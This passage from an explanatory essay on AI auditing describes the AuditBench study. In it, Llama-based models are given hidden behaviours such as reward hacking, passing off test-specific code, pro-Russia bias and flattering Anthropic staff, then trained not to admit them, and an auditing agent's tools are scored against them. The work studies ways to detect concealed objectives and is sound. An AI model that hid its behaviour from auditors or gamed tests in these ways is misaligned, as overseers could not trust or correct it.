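Asking each question several times and adding irrelevant hints as a control can answer the first two objections. The third is partly an argument for testing. The paper accepts that if a model keeps its answer after the words it cited are removed, this may be evidence that its explanation was unfaithful. Judging explanations by their usefulness, as the paper proposes, does not avoid the problem, because the paper also says that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. A doctor who treats the model's reason as an argument to check against the patient's records may not need to know where that reason came from, but an auditor does, because the audit is about the model.

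### Audits of models trained to hide a behaviour

In the hinted-answer test, researchers know which cue to look for. In other studies, researchers give a model a hidden behaviour, and auditors try to find it without being told what it is. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks and colleagues (2025), was an early example. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams in that study detected the model's hidden objective, a form of reward hacking (scoring well in training without doing what the developers wanted). Human teams are scarce, though, and can do a given audit only once, because afterwards they know the answer.

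AuditBench replaces them with a language-model agent (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 56 target models based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each target has one of 14 behaviours. One is subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another is passing off code written to satisfy particular tests as a complete solution. Sheshadri and colleagues instilled each behaviour in some targets with example conversations and in others with 40,000 invented documents describing it.

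The resulting models often admitted to the behaviour when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues considered this unrealistic, so they collected the prompts that had produced admissions and trained the models not to reveal anything in response. One method showed the model only the cleaned-up responses. The other, KTO, also used the original admissions as examples of what to avoid, and it made the models less likely to admit the behaviour.

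The agent could chat with the target and write its instructions, and in most conditions it had one other tool. After 25,000 tokens of investigation, it submitted ten guesses, and another language model checked whether any of them described the behaviour. The agent did 16 runs for each combination of target and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate over all targets (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
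| Text completion, with varied prompts from a helper model | 58.0 |
| Writing the user's next message, with varied prompts from a helper model | 53.2 |
| Forcing the first words of a response, with varied prompts from a helper model | 51.6 |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9 |
| Changing internal activity to make responses more "honest" | 22.3 |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. Without the helper model, they were no better than ordinary chat (34.5 to 35.0%), largely because the agent used them badly or not at all. Tools that read or changed internal activity sometimes helped with models trained on documents, but slightly hurt results on average with KTO-trained models. The "honest" setting often made models report faults they did not have, which led the agent to investigate the wrong things.

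The training method mattered as much as the tool. Across tools, the average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, which had been trained on conversations and then with KTO. Useful evidence didn't always lead the agent to the right answer. For one model that cheated on coding tests, a tool pointed to the input and output format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

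The scoring is generous, since the agent succeeds if any one of its ten guesses is correct, even if it doesn't know which one. Every target also has a planted behaviour, so the success rates do not show how often the agent would wrongly flag a sound model. This matters a great deal if most models are sound.

### Planted behaviours and planted shortcuts

Both kinds of experiment give researchers an answer to score against, but a planted token is a particular word, while a planted behaviour is a less precise description, such as "opposes AI regulation", so someone has to judge whether a guess matches it. Sheshadri and colleagues confirmed that every target showed its planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama model, but they did not remove that model's other quirks, so an agent might find a real problem and receive no credit.

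The biggest difference is that the models in AuditBench went through a separate stage of training that taught them not to reveal the behaviour. A classifier that learns from SNLI to associate "sleeping" with "contradiction" gets no such training. That association is in the training data, and anyone can look for it by training a model on the hypotheses alone. If a language model relies on the same cue but explains that dogs cannot run and sleep at once, it is not necessarily concealing the cue. It has given the usual human reason and may have no way of reporting the real one.

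A poor result on AuditBench is therefore weak evidence that ordinary shortcuts are hard to find. A good result may not apply to ordinary shortcuts either, because the agent can succeed by drawing out what a model learned about its own behaviour, and a model with an ordinary shortcut may have learned nothing about it. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow additional training may leave traces that make their models easier to audit than models whose problems emerged more diffusely.

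The way an auditor confirms a suspicion does carry over. One AuditBench model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and treats everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this. When the agent made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the invented users kept saying that they worked at Anthropic. The agent then posed as users from different AI companies and compared the feedback, much as an auditor of an NLI model would change the premise and check whether the label changes.
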